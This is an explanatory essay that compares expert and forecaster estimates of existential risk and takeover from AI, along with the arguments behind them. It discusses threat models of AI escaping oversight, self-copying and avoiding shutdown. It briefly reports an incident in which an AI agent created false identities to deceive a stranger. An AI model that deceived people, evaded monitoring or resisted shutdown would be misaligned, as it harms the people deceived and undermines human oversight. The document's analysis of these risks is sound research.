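*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. One version of a question, answered by 1,321 of them, asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave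 very large numbers.

The question did not mention misaligned AI. A respondent might have been thinking of a war or an engineered pandemic, so the 5% isn't an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. Other versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

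Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace replies in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

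This is good evidence that the result did not come from a few enthusiasts. It also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject. Grace accepts that the numbers are rough, but thinks they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Other answers in the survey show how much wording matters. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why two nearly identical questions produced dates almost 70 years apart. If wording can move a forecast that far, a median of 5% could reflect a wide range of underlying views. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when she wrote her defence of it in 2025.

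Researchers at University College London asked, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam (2025) describes 3,718 answers. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

Karanam takes this as a corrective to headlines about extinction, but the two surveys are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The London survey shows what is on researchers' minds, but not what probability they would give extinction. According to Grace, it also had a response rate of only 4%.

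*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Their agreement with the researchers adds little independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, including writing about this question.

### Who is answering?

People who specialise in existential risk give much higher figures. In the February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, organisers also asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 public answers had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

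This question covered every cause, including nuclear war, and respondents interpreted it differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survived. Deliberately handing power to AI successors that shared our values would count as disempowerment for some respondents but not for others.

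The organisers had also invited people who work on these dangers, and few people choose that career if they think the danger is negligible. The same effect appeared at a public event at Harvard, where the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% before the event began, about three times the researchers' mean. Carlsmith worries that his own estimate is affected in the same way, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who were already concerned.

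Selection doesn't prove that specialists are wrong. Volcanologists probably worry about volcanoes more than other people do, and they also know more about them. But volcanologists can learn from many past eruptions, while nobody has seen an AI takeover, so it is hard to tell how much of AI specialists' concern comes from knowledge and how much from the views that led them into the field.

### Deaths are not takeovers

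Some forecasters ask about deaths to avoid vague words like "disempowerment". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In that round, a catastrophe meant that over a tenth of humanity died within five years.

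Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

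Each row assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. If the rapid scenario had a 30% chance and the slow one 70%, the overall risk by 2100 would be roughly 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

These figures estimate the chance of this kind of catastrophe, and the chance of an AI takeover could be higher or lower. A takeover that killed fewer than a tenth of humanity would not count, and some writers expect takeovers to be fairly bloodless. A gradual loss of control that shrank the population over many decades would not count either. But a war in which human governments used AI weapons could count, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order.

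The panel's answers are more useful for showing what experts think drives the danger. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

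### Whose forecasts deserve weight?

One way to choose between forecasters is to see who has been right before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 varied widely. One reader of the published answers calculated that the middle 90% ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

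*What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts.

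But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk, including the risk from AI.

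The superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to discount their low estimates somewhat, if those estimates depend on slow progress. That record is much weaker evidence about what very capable AI would do, because someone can badly underestimate how soon AI will succeed at mathematics and still be right that it won't seize power.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that tested whether 11 people "concerned" about AI risk and 11 sceptics could persuade each other. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

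The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several of the concerned participants who became less worried credited the attention that politicians and the public had started giving AI, not anything the sceptics had said. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

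The definition of catastrophe partly explains why estimates differ. Participants had to estimate the chance of extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive in a booming economy would not count, so a sceptic could give 0.12% and still think that AI would end up running the world.

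Many of the sceptics did think something like this, but on a much longer timescale. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. So they mostly agreed that very capable AI was coming, but disagreed about how long it would then take to displace humans.

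The groups were also much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy. Comparing only their forecasts up to 2100 therefore makes their views of AI look more different than they are.

Most of the main estimates so far answer different questions.

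| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25% |
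| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% or 10%, depending on progress |
| Concerned group, May 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI by 2100 | Median 20% |
| Sceptics, May 2023 | The same | Median 0.12% |

Only the last two rows share the same wording and deadline, yet one figure is more than 150 times the other, so different definitions can't fully explain why the estimates differ.

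### Why evidence moves people so little

Participants in the project looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their views together. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

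Part of the reason is mathematical. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it would lower her estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise her estimate to 29.7%, because

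0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A sceptic who starts at 1% might move to 3.4% after an alarming event, or to 0.4% without one. Even 3.4% would be far below the concerned group's estimates.

The sceptics cared more about demonstrations than theory. They wanted to see AI systems seeking power or developing lethal technology, while the concerned group mostly wanted to see progress in alignment research. The July 2026 incident, in which an agent created false identities to deceive a stranger, is partly the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted. It doesn't meet the criteria in the METR question, because UK AISI found no attempt to break out of the test's secure environment and the agents showed no aim that lasted beyond their task.

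The two groups' answers to specific questions reflected different underlying views of how the world works. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction would be very surprising. The concerned group reasoned that sharing a planet with a more intelligent species is dangerous, because many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps.

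Low and high estimates can lead to the same policies. Some of the sceptics called their own figures worryingly high. One argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of most people dying as to a 25% chance.

### Where should an estimate start?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from history, before considering arguments specific to AI. He collected "reference classes", or sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and measured how often each kind of event had ended badly.

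Estimates of how likely misaligned AI is to shape the future depend heavily on what AI is compared to. In some places, up to 67% of large animal species died out after humans arrived. By contrast, none of the known threats to humanity examined, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, had more than about a 0.06% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years.

Past inventions are harder to use, because none has wiped us out and none could have done so without removing the people who keep the records. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method that never gives a zero. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, it estimates the chance for the next one as

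0.5/(*n* + 1).

The estimate is about 6% if we count seven broad kinds of invention and about 0.6% if we count 80 separate inventions. These figures are close to the ends of his own range, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from how we choose to count.

Freitas-Groff finds starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 that range from one in 10,000 to one in six. His estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%. He expects the right figure for existential risk to lie between the two sets of estimates. Without relying on any theory of AI behaviour, these historical comparisons support AI gaining a great deal of control more strongly than AI killing everyone. He calls the exercise rough, and it can't settle the matter because each side can choose the comparison that suits it.

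### Four ways to survive

Most arguments about AI risk describe ways humanity could be destroyed, each of which sceptics call speculative. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead considers how humanity would survive. It describes four possibilities and raises a difficulty for each.

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI has improved quickly, and companies are spending enormous sums to improve it further.
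- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy us. But the whole world would have to agree to this, and everyone would be tempted to cheat.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us. But resources are scarce and people will want to control AI, so its interests may conflict with ours.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy us. But the more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable this would have to be.

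Humanity survives if any one of these comes true. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are their probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

Someone who gives each a 68% chance gets about 1%, someone who gives each 50% gets about 6%, and someone who gives each 10% gets about 66%. People can therefore reach very different totals without holding an extreme view on any single question.

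The most extreme totals do require extreme views. Getting LeCun's 0.01% requires giving each possibility a 90% chance, or being almost certain of one of them. Getting Yampolskiy's 99.9% requires giving each no more than about one chance in 4,000. It is hard to see how anyone could know enough about four such different questions to be that confident.

The formula has the same weakness as Carlsmith's, because the four possibilities are connected. If alignment fails because AI systems are good at hiding their aims, oversight will probably fail too. But if a serious accident shows that alignment is failing, a ban becomes more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast in the 2026 expert panel was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's release on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release is still far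 easier than enforcing a worldwide ban.

Cappelen and colleagues think their approach puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) likewise describes a decision-maker who starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looks for ways humanity might survive. Starting from this assumption is useful because it makes optimists explain what they are relying on, but it adds no evidence. One critic also argues that the authors never show why extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with us.

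In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humans could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that their estimates cover thousands of years, over which even ordinary countries might cause a disaster on the scale of extinction. This makes their estimates hard to compare with forecasts for 2070 or 2100. They also define doom differently, including people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives but excluding a future in which AI governs and people remain fairly free.

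### The case for near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think extinction is almost certain if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, but they also think the world could ban it. Someone could accept their whole argument and still put the overall risk at 50% if they thought a lasting ban was as likely as not.

They are confident because they believe training shapes an AI's behaviour but leaves its underlying aims largely to chance. They imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to care about moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks, any of which could result in a red barn. A far more intelligent version would find better ways to satisfy the same drive, and most of them would have nothing to do with barns. They think the outcome is as predictable as a person losing to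 a strong chess program, even though nobody can predict the moves.

A sympathetic reviewer of the book put the risk from misaligned AI at only 2.6%, on the grounds that five separate things would have to go wrong. The reviewer gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents and a 30% chance that ordinary training then leaves them dangerously misaligned. There was a 30% chance that better alignment methods fail as well, a 40% chance that no near miss leads people to shut the project down, and an 80% chance that the AI is then able to win:

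0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

Even with a 90% chance of failure at each of the five stages, the reviewer noted, the total would be only 59%.

The reviewer also disputed the book's comparison of training to evolution, arguing that nobody was trying to make our ancestors care about having descendants, whereas developers can try to instil particular aims and penalise any move towards taking over. The reviewer added that existing models seemed friendly, but this is less reassuring given Mythos 5's later conduct.

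Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the stages share a cause. If training cannot produce aims that last as a system becomes more intelligent, both ordinary training and cleverer methods will probably fail. Raising the probability of failure at each of those two stages from 30% to 90% increases the reviewer's total from 2.6% to about 23%. That is still well short of near-certainty, which would also require confidence that no near miss would stop the project. MacAskill, who has also reviewed the book, puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%.

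### What the two sides actually dispute

If people disagreed mainly because they had different values, better evidence about AI would not do much to resolve the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find the source of the disagreement by analyzing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many leading AI researchers and critics. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found 7,526 pairs with conflicting conclusions.

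For each pair of guests, they looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the two settled everything else. About 40% were about causes, such as whether a well-designed AI would ever want to harm people, and 26% were about what will happen, such as how quickly AI will improve. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up nearly 39% of the premises. Another 11% were about values.

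Podcast guests are not a random sample, and language models can misread what someone left unsaid. But the result agrees with what the Forecasting Research Institute found when it brought the two sides together for eight weeks. Definitions also caused few of the disagreements on the podcast, although they matter a great deal in surveys. Guests were explaining why AI would or wouldn't get out of control, and they could do that without deciding exactly what counts as doom.

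LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, are at opposite ends of the published range. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so people can develop countermeasures as they go. He imagines everyone having a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a serious fault for a century or more, while changing itself and facing hostile people. Humanity could not recover from extinction the way a company can recover from a cybersecurity mistake.

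Koçak and colleagues find that both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. The men disagree mainly about whether AI capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a bad one.

Neither argument justifies as much confidence as its author has. LeCun's spam filter works only if the assistant is loyal to its user, which requires a solution to the alignment problem. Yampolskiy shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety forever. The remaining risk depends on how often control fails and how long people need it. A 0.1% chance of losing control each year would add up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

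Some of the disagreement is about things people can observe. With each new generation of models, people can see whether capabilities are still improving in steps small enough for developers to find and fix the faults of the previous generation. It is much harder to learn in advance whether humanity could recover from a serious loss of control, because small failures involve AI systems that people can still switch off.
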